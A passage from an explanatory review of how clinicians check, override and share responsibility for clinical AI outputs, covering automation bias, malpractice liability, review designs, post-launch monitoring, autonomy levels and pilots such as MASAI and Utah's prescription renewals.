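The radiologist therefore lost much by rejecting a correct output, but gained little or nothing when the system had made the same mistake as she had. A cautious radiologist might respond by accepting findings that she doubts, and patients would then have more unnecessary scans and biopsies. The trial process makes this worse. If she rejects 100 findings and is right about 95 of them, those 95 patients have no injury to sue over, so a jury would only see cases from the other five.

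Information about the system's mistakes can help correct that impression. In the same study, fewer participants sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI's positive findings were false. If a hospital measures the positive predictive value of its alerts, its staff can use the results in their own defence as well as when caring for patients. A radiologist could show, for instance, that only one in seven of the software's findings had been correct in that department.

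Participants in both experiments judged short written stories without hearing rival experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also end without a verdict. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which facts make jurors suspicious than of how often doctors would lose.

Mello and Guha (2024), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, searched American case law and found only about 50 decisions on physical injuries involving software, few of which concerned AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the relevant cases, a patient's family argued that the design of an ordering system had led a doctor to believe wrongly that continuous oxygen monitoring was in place. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to go ahead. The case concerned an ordinary ordering screen, not AI, but it suggests that a developer can still be responsible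 for an error when a clinician contributed to it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish set out the idea of the moral crumple zone, which the PSA workshop's report also raised. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame when it fails. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts of the accident stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve closed.

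When a nurse must approve an alert without seeing why it fired, her hospital can name her as the person who made the decision, and the developer can point to an instruction telling users to apply their own judgment. Critics of human review conclude that companies sometimes want a person in the loop mainly so that there is someone to blame. That intention is hard to prove, but even without it the nurse can end up with the blame if the company gives her the final decision without the time or information to make it.

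According to the plaintiffs, the doctors who signed the insurance denials mostly did not suffer for them, unlike the people in Elish's examples. Their signatures let the insurer say that a physician had made the decision, as its documents promised. A nominal reviewer can therefore protect a company before anything goes wrong, by making an automated decision look like a professional one, and afterwards, by taking the blame.

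### When a company blames the person who did not override

In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and an injury, so the defendant is no longer liable. Suppose a sepsis system wrongly recommends a large volume of fluid for a patient with failing kidneys. A nurse follows the recommendation and the patient is harmed. The developer could argue that the nurse should have noticed the patient's dialysis catheter, and that her failure to override the output was a superseding cause.

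The argument would often fail under existing law, because a later mistake does not usually break the chain of causation if the defendant could have foreseen it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong outputs, so a developer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a nurse doing so. The defence would be stronger if the nurse had ignored an obvious warning on the screen. Even a weak defence can still help a company, because the patient has to spend time and money answering it and may settle for less.

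AB 2575, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited the argument that a worker was to blame for failing to override the system. The text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis applied to anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system, and CalMatters' digests show that a similar clause remained in the final version. California already bars such defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. With both rules in place, a company could not have escaped liability by blaming only the machine or only the worker.

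The clause was narrower than it may sound, because the committee's text still let defendants dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways and present evidence of other people's share of the fault. If a jury assigned 50% of the fault for a patient's injury to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the nurse, the clause would have stopped the developer from using the nurse's mistake to escape its 50%, but the nurse would still have been responsible for her 20%. The clause therefore protected the patient's claim against the companies more than it protected the nurse.

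In April, legislators had removed some of the bill's other help for workers. One deleted provision declared that employers should not penalise workers for relying in good faith on technology the employer had approved. Another would have told staff that developers and health care organisations may be liable for harm from AI. Before those changes, a coalition of opponents that included doctors and hospitals had argued that the bill would create "perverse liability incentives". Developers might, for example, add more warnings to strengthen their legal defence, which would give clinicians even more alerts to dismiss. That is a reasonable concern about liability in general, but less so about this clause, because developers would have been liable for their own carelessness in most cases anyway.

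### Authority without responsibility

Protecting practitioners from blame for errors that began with a system could remedy the crumple zone, but it could also discourage them from checking or rejecting outputs. If a law protected any doctor who followed software that her hospital had approved, she would have no legal reason to check an output and would take on legal risk whenever she rejected one. An injured patient might also find that nobody was liable, if the software had met every technical standard and the doctor was immune.

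The reports about insurers suggest how people use final authority when they face few consequences for their decisions. A medical director can overrule the software, but she seldom answers to a patient for agreeing with it, and her employer rewards speed. If the allegations are true, the result was that claims were denied at a rate of one a second. A surgeon with the same power to decide has better reasons to be careful, because she may meet the patient afterwards and may have to defend her decision in court.

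This is a strong argument for leaving some responsibility with practitioners, but not all of it. The threat of a lawsuit can make a nurse check more carefully only if checking is possible. If she had 90 seconds for the alert and the screen hid the readings behind it, a larger penalty would not have helped her find the error. A court that can divide the fault can take this into account by asking who set the pace of work, who hid the readings, and whether she overlooked something obvious.

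## Which working arrangements make checking and rejection effective?

A hospital usually decides how much time a nurse has for an alert, which readings the screen shows her, and whether she sees the output before or after she examines the patient. Researchers have studied some of these choices far more than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together on health care tasks. Explanations and displays of the system's confidence featured in 53 of them. Only 11 proposed making ways to contest or override outputs part of routine use, and six proposed continuing to monitor a tool after launch.

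Of the 140 studies, 121 reported favourable findings. Strong and colleagues caution against treating that as a measure of benefit, because a study could count as favourable if clinicians worked faster or liked the tool. Neither finding shows that clinicians would have rejected a wrong output.

### Clinician first or AI first

The order of work is easy to change. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven doctors gave the program the case and read its suggestions (five possible diagnoses and seven next steps) before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources,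 then gave the program both the case and their answers, and decided whether to change anything. For both groups, the program could also show where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticise each diagnosis.

Doctors in the second group scored an average of 75% before they consulted the program and 82% afterwards. Those who saw its suggestions first scored 85%, and the program alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the groups may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's suggestions first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

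The trial does not show that the AI should always go first, because the program was better at these cases than the average unaided doctor, and anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order helps doctors to reject wrong advice. In the second group, the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases after doctors took advice and got worse in 12.

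The order of work also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases, although the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's answers. Doctors who answered first therefore got a less independent second opinion, which may be partly why they gained less. Software could prevent this by storing the doctor's answer, running the model on the case alone, and then comparing the two. Lopez and colleagues similarly advise getting a model's answer before showing it the doctor's, but the trial did not test this arrangement.

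An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but an ordinary chatbot. Sánchez reports that doctors scored 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The structured program seems to have helped doctors use the model better. However, participants in the later trial were also more used to such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

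### Asking for an answer first

Requiring clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the output is meant to make them look at the evidence and give them something to compare the output with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared designs that made people stop and think, such as asking for their decision before showing the AI's, with designs that only added an explanation. People followed wrong suggestions less often with the first kind of design, but they liked it less. The participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the result may not carry over to a busy ward.

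Committing to an answer before seeing the algorithm's output does more against weak automation bias than against the strong form, in which people see the contrary evidence and defer anyway. The dermatology doctors who used CORA had all answered before seeing the program's answer, yet they sometimes gave up a correct answer when the program gave a different one.

A sepsis alert interrupts the nurse before she can give her own assessment. A ward could address this by asking nurses to record how worried they are about each patient whenever they take routine observations. If an alert then fired, the screen could show the nurse's last entry beside it. The entries would also identify patients who worried a nurse but triggered no alert, which a right to override alerts can't do.

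Telling people to be careful has had mixed results. Accuracy warnings helped the doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1, but the word "Verify" on the screen in Skitka's experiment made no difference. A warning that appears with every output doesn't help people tell which outputs are wrong.

### Explanations

The studies in Strong and colleagues' review proposed explanations more often than any other safeguard. In theory, a clinician will reject an output if the explanation shows a bad reason for it.

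In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. For some clinicians, the software also marked the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced its advice. Biased advice lowered accuracy from a baseline of 73% by 11.3 percentage points without the marks and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *From model failure to system harm* cites the experiment as evidence that such explanations do not reliably protect clinicians.

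Newer research has not overturned that result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a map of what had influenced it. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and only slightly higher, 88.5%, with the map as well. In another, 118 non-experts saw different kinds of explanation. They best understood and most trusted the kind that showed how an image would have to change for the software to reach a different answer, but more trust helps only when the software is right.

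Strong and colleagues also found mixed results. Of the 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of the AI's confidence, 38 reported that these features made outputs easier to interpret or improved accuracy. But 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Khanna and colleagues' study fits this second finding, since their medical students did worse when wrong advice came with reasons.

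These results are less puzzling if explanations help mainly by pointing to something the clinician can check. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the software found its evidence, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. A list of the readings behind a sepsis alert is more useful because it shows the nurse which reading to repeat. If the alert depends on a pulse of 130 and she knows the patient has just been walking with a physiotherapist, she can let him rest, take his pulse again and use the new reading to judge whether to doubt the alert.

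### Uncertainty and referral

A display of uncertainty is meant to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The figures must be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the outputs marked "70%" are right. Everett and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes suggested different diagnoses for the same case, which is another sign of uncertainty. A hospital could run a model several times and alert the doctor when its answers differ, although a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

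Clinicians may ignore a number on a screen, so some designs refer doubtful cases to a person. *AI Triage in Primary Care* proposes that software for general practices display an "override required" prompt in high-risk borderline cases.

Referral works only if the outputs that a system marks as doubtful include enough of its errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a doctor who gives them all equal attention catches 25 of the errors. The hospital then has her concentrate on the 200 outputs marked as doubtful, where she catches 80% of errors, and glance at the other 800, where she catches 20%. If 35 of the errors are among the doubtful outputs, she catches 28 there and three elsewhere, for a total of 31. If only 20 are, she catches 16 there and six elsewhere, for a total of 22, fewer than the 25 she caught before. A hospital should therefore find out how many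 of a system's errors it marks as doubtful before letting staff check the other outputs less closely.

Software can also withhold its recommendation when the clinician would probably do better alone, and *From model failure to system harm* cites one such method that reduces automation bias. The screen would need to show that the system has withheld its recommendation. Otherwise a radiologist might read an unmarked scan as normal and make the error of omission that withholding was meant to prevent.

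### Planted test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener straight away whether she caught them. This measures vigilance and makes weapons seem less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A good AI system's errors are rare too, so its users face the same difficulty.

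Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, apply a similar principle to AI in drug development. They treat human review as a safety control that a company has to validate as part of the workflow, instead of assuming it works. A hospital could test how well doctors review AI scribes' notes by occasionally adding a false sentence to a draft. The software would have to reveal the sentence as soon as the doctor approved the note, and remove it before the note entered the record. If the removal failed, the hospital would have put false information into a patient's file.

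Testing nurses with a false sepsis alert about a real patient would be too dangerous, because a nurse might act on it. Nurses can judge recorded cases instead, although they will know that they are being tested. If 30 nurses each judge four cases a month, the ward collects 120 answers, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Four answers are far too few to judge one nurse, because someone who catches half of all errors would still catch all four in one month out of 16. It would therefore make sense to use the results to assess the arrangement and the training, not to rank staff.

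### Training

Twenty hours of AI training did not prevent automation bias among the physicians in Pakistan. A general course can teach clinicians that models make mistakes, but to judge whether a particular output is wrong, they also have to know the disease, the patient and how that tool tends to behave. Sánchez similarly writes that, in diagnosis generally, gaps in knowledge contribute to errors about as much as biases do, and that teaching people to resist their biases has had inconsistent results.

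Training on a specific tool looks more promising. In Strong and colleagues' review, studies that taught people about the tool, its explanations and its uncertainty reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. The review found that training was associated with these improvements, but did not show that it caused them.

Some hospitals already collect the material for such training. NYU Langone Health runs new tools in the background for months and then shows the alerts to a small group of physicians, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. A hospital that did this would have a stock of false alerts from its own patients. Staff could practise telling these from sound alerts and learn after each case whether they were right. They might learn, for example, that the tool often mistakes the effects of dialysis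 for sepsis.

### Keeping the skill

Training is of little use if the practitioner later loses the ability to do the task herself. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video as she works. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

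Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined without AI.

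The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes may account for some of the fall. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been rushed. They also found adenomas in only about 25% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since trials show that the software raises detection, this suggests that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients contributed to the fall.

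Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen rather than lost any skill, and that habit could wear off within days. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it twice, a few weeks apart. Strong and colleagues found that few studies had mentioned loss of skill and that none had systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it. Trainees need a separate study, because someone who has always worked with the software may never acquire the skill.

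Doctors could practise without the software by switching it off regularly, but if the figures from the randomised trial held, they would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients examined on those days. Practising on recorded videos avoids this harm. On a sepsis ward, nurses could practise on every shift, without withholding anything from the patient, by recording their own concern before any alert appears.

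### After the tool goes live

Hospitals seem to consult clinicians much more before launching an AI tool than afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may have had such an arrangement without reporting it. Still, the guidance that hospitals might consult has the same gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision support systems and found that none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring these systems once they are on the market.

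Some large hospitals have staff who check AI tools. Mount Sinai in New York has an independent team that tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them in use, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Mount Sinai has more than 100 AI uses running, so the workload is considerable. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* suggests a standing 30-minute review and says that monthly checks are enough for routine tools. If each of 100 tools had its own 30-minute review every month, the reviews would take 50 hours a month.

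Such a review naturally starts with an override log. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats edits, overrides and acceptances as evidence that a hospital can learn from. The log should record the tool's output and version, what the clinician did, and why. To find errors that nobody rejected, reviewers also need a random sample of accepted outputs and a list of patients who fell ill without an alert.

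Someone must then be able to act on what the reviewers find. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner, and that the hospital decide before launch which problems would require action, such as a rise in false positives or important missed cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the hospital must be able to suspend a tool or return to an earlier version. A committee that meets monthly can't respond to an update that goes wrong at night, so someone on duty needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the ward needs a way of working without it.

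Neither proposal specifies how bad the figures must get before someone acts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measurements should trigger action as an open question. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found that the evidence on particular monitoring methods was sparse and varied.

Small numbers make the choice harder. In the ward from the earlier table where 2% of patients have the condition, 16 of the 114 alerts per 1,000 patients are right. If the hospital acts when eight or fewer are right, an alert that was as good as ever would fall that low by chance only about once in every 65 batches of 1,000 patients. But a ward with 30 beds and an average stay of five and a half days takes six months to admit 1,000 patients, and a faulty update could do harm for most of that time. Pooling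 data from several wards gives a faster answer but can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

### A protocol for one ward

Suppose this 30-bed ward, where about 20 patients develop sepsis every six months, plans to introduce a sepsis alert. The protocol below combines the arrangements that seem most useful. Most of its steps rest on indirect evidence, and some are untested.

1. The hospital runs the alert silently for six months and has doctors establish which patients had sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a statement of expert opinion, describes silent running as an option for high-risk tools, and Dutta and colleagues' study in Massachusetts shows that it is feasible. Twenty cases are too few for one ward, however. If the alert caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the hospital should include similar wards.

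2. Nurses and doctors practise on recorded alerts from the silent period, half of them false, and learn the answer after each one. Studies link training on a specific tool to better reliance, but this form of it is untested.

3. At each round of observations, the nurse records whether she is worried about the patient. The support for this comes from experiments on other tasks, in which people decided before they saw the AI's answer. It is untested for sepsis alerts.

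4. When an alert fires, the screen lists the readings behind it, with their times, next to the nurse's last entry. She repeats any doubtful reading and looks for anything that would make the standard treatment dangerous, such as a dialysis catheter. The trials of explanations mostly used marked images or written reasons, so a list of checkable readings is a reasonable but untested variation.

5. The nurse accepts or rejects the alert, and either choice takes one line of explanation. She needs nobody's approval to reject it, but if she and the charge nurse disagree about treatment, a doctor sees the patient at once. The randomised experiment in which extra effort discouraged people from correcting wrong suggestions supports making the two choices equally easy. The rule about calling a doctor is untested, although it would have helped Hart.

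6. Each nurse judges four recorded test cases a month, and the ward reports only its overall catch rate. Airports use the method, but it is untested for this purpose.

7. Once a month, a nurse and a doctor review ten rejected alerts, ten accepted ones and every case of sepsis that had no alert. They judge each decision from what the chart contained at the time, before they learn how the patient fared. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a checklist for NHS hospitals, draws partly on a study of disagreements between clinicians and AI, but whether such reviews improve later decisions is untested.

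8. The charge nurse on duty can switch the alert off immediately, and the clinical owner decides when to restore it. The ward then returns to screening patients by hand, which staff practise twice a year. The colonoscopy study is a reason to practise, but nobody knows whether twice a year is enough.

Checking the alerts would take the nurses a modest 19 hours over six months, if each of the 114 patients triggers one alert and each check takes ten minutes. The test cases would take 36 hours at three minutes each, and recording a nurse's concern for 30 patients four times a day would take about 30 hours at five seconds an entry. These last two steps take the most time and are among those with the least direct evidence. The hospital could introduce them on some wards before others, choosing the order at random, and compare how often staff reject the recorded false alerts.

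## Must a person review every output?

A nurse on the ward in the protocol can respond to every alert because there are few. A national screening programme or a prescription service produces far more outputs, and people disagree about whether someone must approve each one. The WMA wants a physician to approve each output before it affects care, while the AMA asks only that tools work at the treating physician's direction.

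Opponents of requiring a person to review every output argue that the review can be a mere formality, as patients allege of Cigna's one-second denials. A reviewer can also make results worse if the system is more accurate than she is. Where there is no doctor, a rule that requires one may leave patients without even the system's help.

Some of these doubts come from within the professions. In *To err is human*, Raj Rattan (2026), dental director at the MPS, warns that as AI improves, the clinician may become the "weak link" who introduces errors into an otherwise reliable system. He does not think this has happened yet, because current systems are fragile and cannot fully understand what a patient values.

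### Doctors, AI and the two together

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared doctors, AI and doctors using AI on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They altered the details of 100 cases to protect the patients, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm. Then 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, could consult GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use any tool for the other two.

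The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, and the gap between those who used it and those who did not was larger still. But physicians who used AI scored lower than leading models working alone. These physicians averaged fewer than two exchanges with GPT-5.4 per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. This was disuse, and requiring a doctor's approval does not prevent it, because a doctor who reviews an output can discard the best part of it.

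The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's. This result supports improving how doctors use AI more than it supports removing the doctor.

The scoring may have favoured the models. A plan lost marks for each appropriate step it did not mention, and many of the omitted steps were patient advice or follow-up, which a doctor might provide without writing down. Language models had also generated the list of possible actions, so it could have left out good ideas that only a doctor would have had.

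The models were far from safe by themselves. They made errors that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice. But doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any of the models.

Earlier trials found a similar pattern. In 2025, Goh and colleagues reported that doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions than doctors without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. The group's 2024 trial on diagnosis found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4. Doctors using Everett and colleagues' program did not outscore the program alone.

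Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise newer reviews of such research, which find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several kinds of diagnostic task. The size of the benefit varies, and biases in the studies and in what gets published remain a serious concern.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. Adding a reviewer therefore seems to help most when the reviewer is good at the task. This is easy to forget when a rule requires only that the reviewer be licensed.

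### Why an average does not decide a case

Suppose a hospital has 800 ordinary cases and 200 unusual ones. Software is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones, while doctors are right in 80% of both. The hospital would get 900 decisions right by using only the software, 800 by using only doctors, and 920 by giving the unusual cases to doctors and the rest to the software.

But the hospital has to recognise the unusual cases in advance. If only half of the 200 cases it sends to doctors are unusual, the total falls to 895, slightly worse than leaving everything to the software. The average does not show whether the hospital can sort cases well enough.

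Tests with written cases also leave out examining the patient, which is how Hart found the catheter, and choosing which facts to record. Accuracy does not determine who should answer to the patient for a bad decision, or who should ask her what risks she is willing to take.

### Where there is no doctor to ask

The case against compulsory review is strongest where there are no reviewers. Legal scholars in South Africa have argued that in many poor and rural areas, AI does work that no medical expert is available to do. Health workers in remote parts of Nigeria have used an app to detect birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. Clinics in India have used algorithms to detect malaria where microscopists are scarce. If the law required an expert to approve each result, these patients might get no result.

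These scholars would move the main responsibility for oversight from the clinician to the state, which would certify and regulate each system before anyone used it. They base this on the human right to benefit from scientific progress, which they say requires governments to provide both access and safety.

Suppose 1,000 people in a district have a cough, and 50 of them have tuberculosis. The only trained reader has time for 200 chest X-rays and recognises 80% of cases, so if she reads 200 at random, she finds about eight. Software that recognises only 70% of cases but processes every X-ray finds 35. Requiring her to confirm each result would leave more patients undiagnosed than the software's mistakes do. She could still review the 200 X-rays for which the software's results are least certain.

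In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe software in Tanzania that can check X-rays for tuberculosis without a trained reader on site. They say that patients are not told a computer has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a person to check it. Someone with a false positive result will probably have further tests, but someone with a false negative may go home untreated and infect others. In Ghana, telephone chatbots advise people whether to seek care, and for some users this may be the only assessment they get.

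Brown and Yamoah argue that every such system must have a built-in way for a patient or clinician to get a person to review the output before anyone acts on it. They would make this a condition of buying the system, however accurate it is. They also want patients to receive a plain explanation, in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data.

Review on request does not require a doctor to see every output, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. A clinic could send disputed X-rays to a radiologist in another city. But a patient reassured by a false negative has no reason to ask for a review, so the clinic would also need to check some negative results itself. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as proposals for testing, and nobody has shown that poorly staffed clinics can provide these reviews.

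The South African proposal also has a practical weakness. It relies on the state to certify and monitor systems, but Brown and Yamoah cite research that found no African country had implemented formal AI regulation by 2024. A country with too few radiologists may also have too few people who can test radiology software. Joint certification by several countries might help, if someone also tested the software on local patients.

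### Five levels of autonomy

Arguments about "autonomous AI" often group together systems that do very different things. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale. The examples in the table apply their definitions but do not come from the paper.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Provides information | A search tool that finds a guideline |
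| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends or warns | A sepsis alert |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | A laboratory order that needs a doctor's approval |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval of each case | Software that renews certain prescriptions by itself |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | A system that adjusts a patient's treatment for months (hypothetical) |

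Liu and Liu call the point between A2 and A3, where case-by-case approval ends, the delegation boundary. At A2, the person's authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If the allegations about Cigna are true, its doctors' approval was hardly informed, and its system was nominally A2 but worked much more like A3.

The scale classifies a particular task and action in its workflow, not a whole product, so one program can be at several levels at once. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, so a higher level is not a goal in itself. They also propose a written record of what each system may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that justifies that authority with evidence from the place where the system is used. Researchers have not yet tested whether different assessors would assign the same system to the same level.

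Delegation has some precedent. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no specialist needs to interpret. It does one narrow task, and a patient with a positive result then sees a specialist.

### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to score each woman's risk, then gave most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The final results appeared in January 2026.

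The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that, among nearly 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference could be due to chance, and the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm.

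On Liu and Liu's scale, the AI's marks are A1, because a radiologist decides what each mammogram shows. The decision that one reader is enough looks more like A3, because the software makes it for each woman without anyone's approval. The trial is strong evidence for delegating that decision, but it does not support removing the last radiologist, because a person still read every mammogram.

England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

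### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has chosen to delegate some prescription renewals to software. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

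The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy (A2). For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards (A3). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would protect patients much less. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026.

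In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

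The rise from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it seems. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also the company's own physicians, and they relied on information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with one another, and that the state has since started an independent evaluation.

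About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the pilot with a physician approving every renewal, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen without that approval. Even if 250 patients completed the first phase without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%.

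In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness, and opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before the next phase. That reply addressed the immediate concern, but it left the objection to the later phases unanswered.

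The legal scholar Michelle Mello is more open to the idea. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she points out that renewals add unpaid work to doctors' heavy administrative load and that many long-term prescriptions change little. If doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, a program that asks about side effects every time could be safer. To find out, the state would have to compare the software with ordinary renewals by patients' own doctors, and the published agreement rates don't provide that comparison.

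### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, go further with an app that examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards. They will then check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

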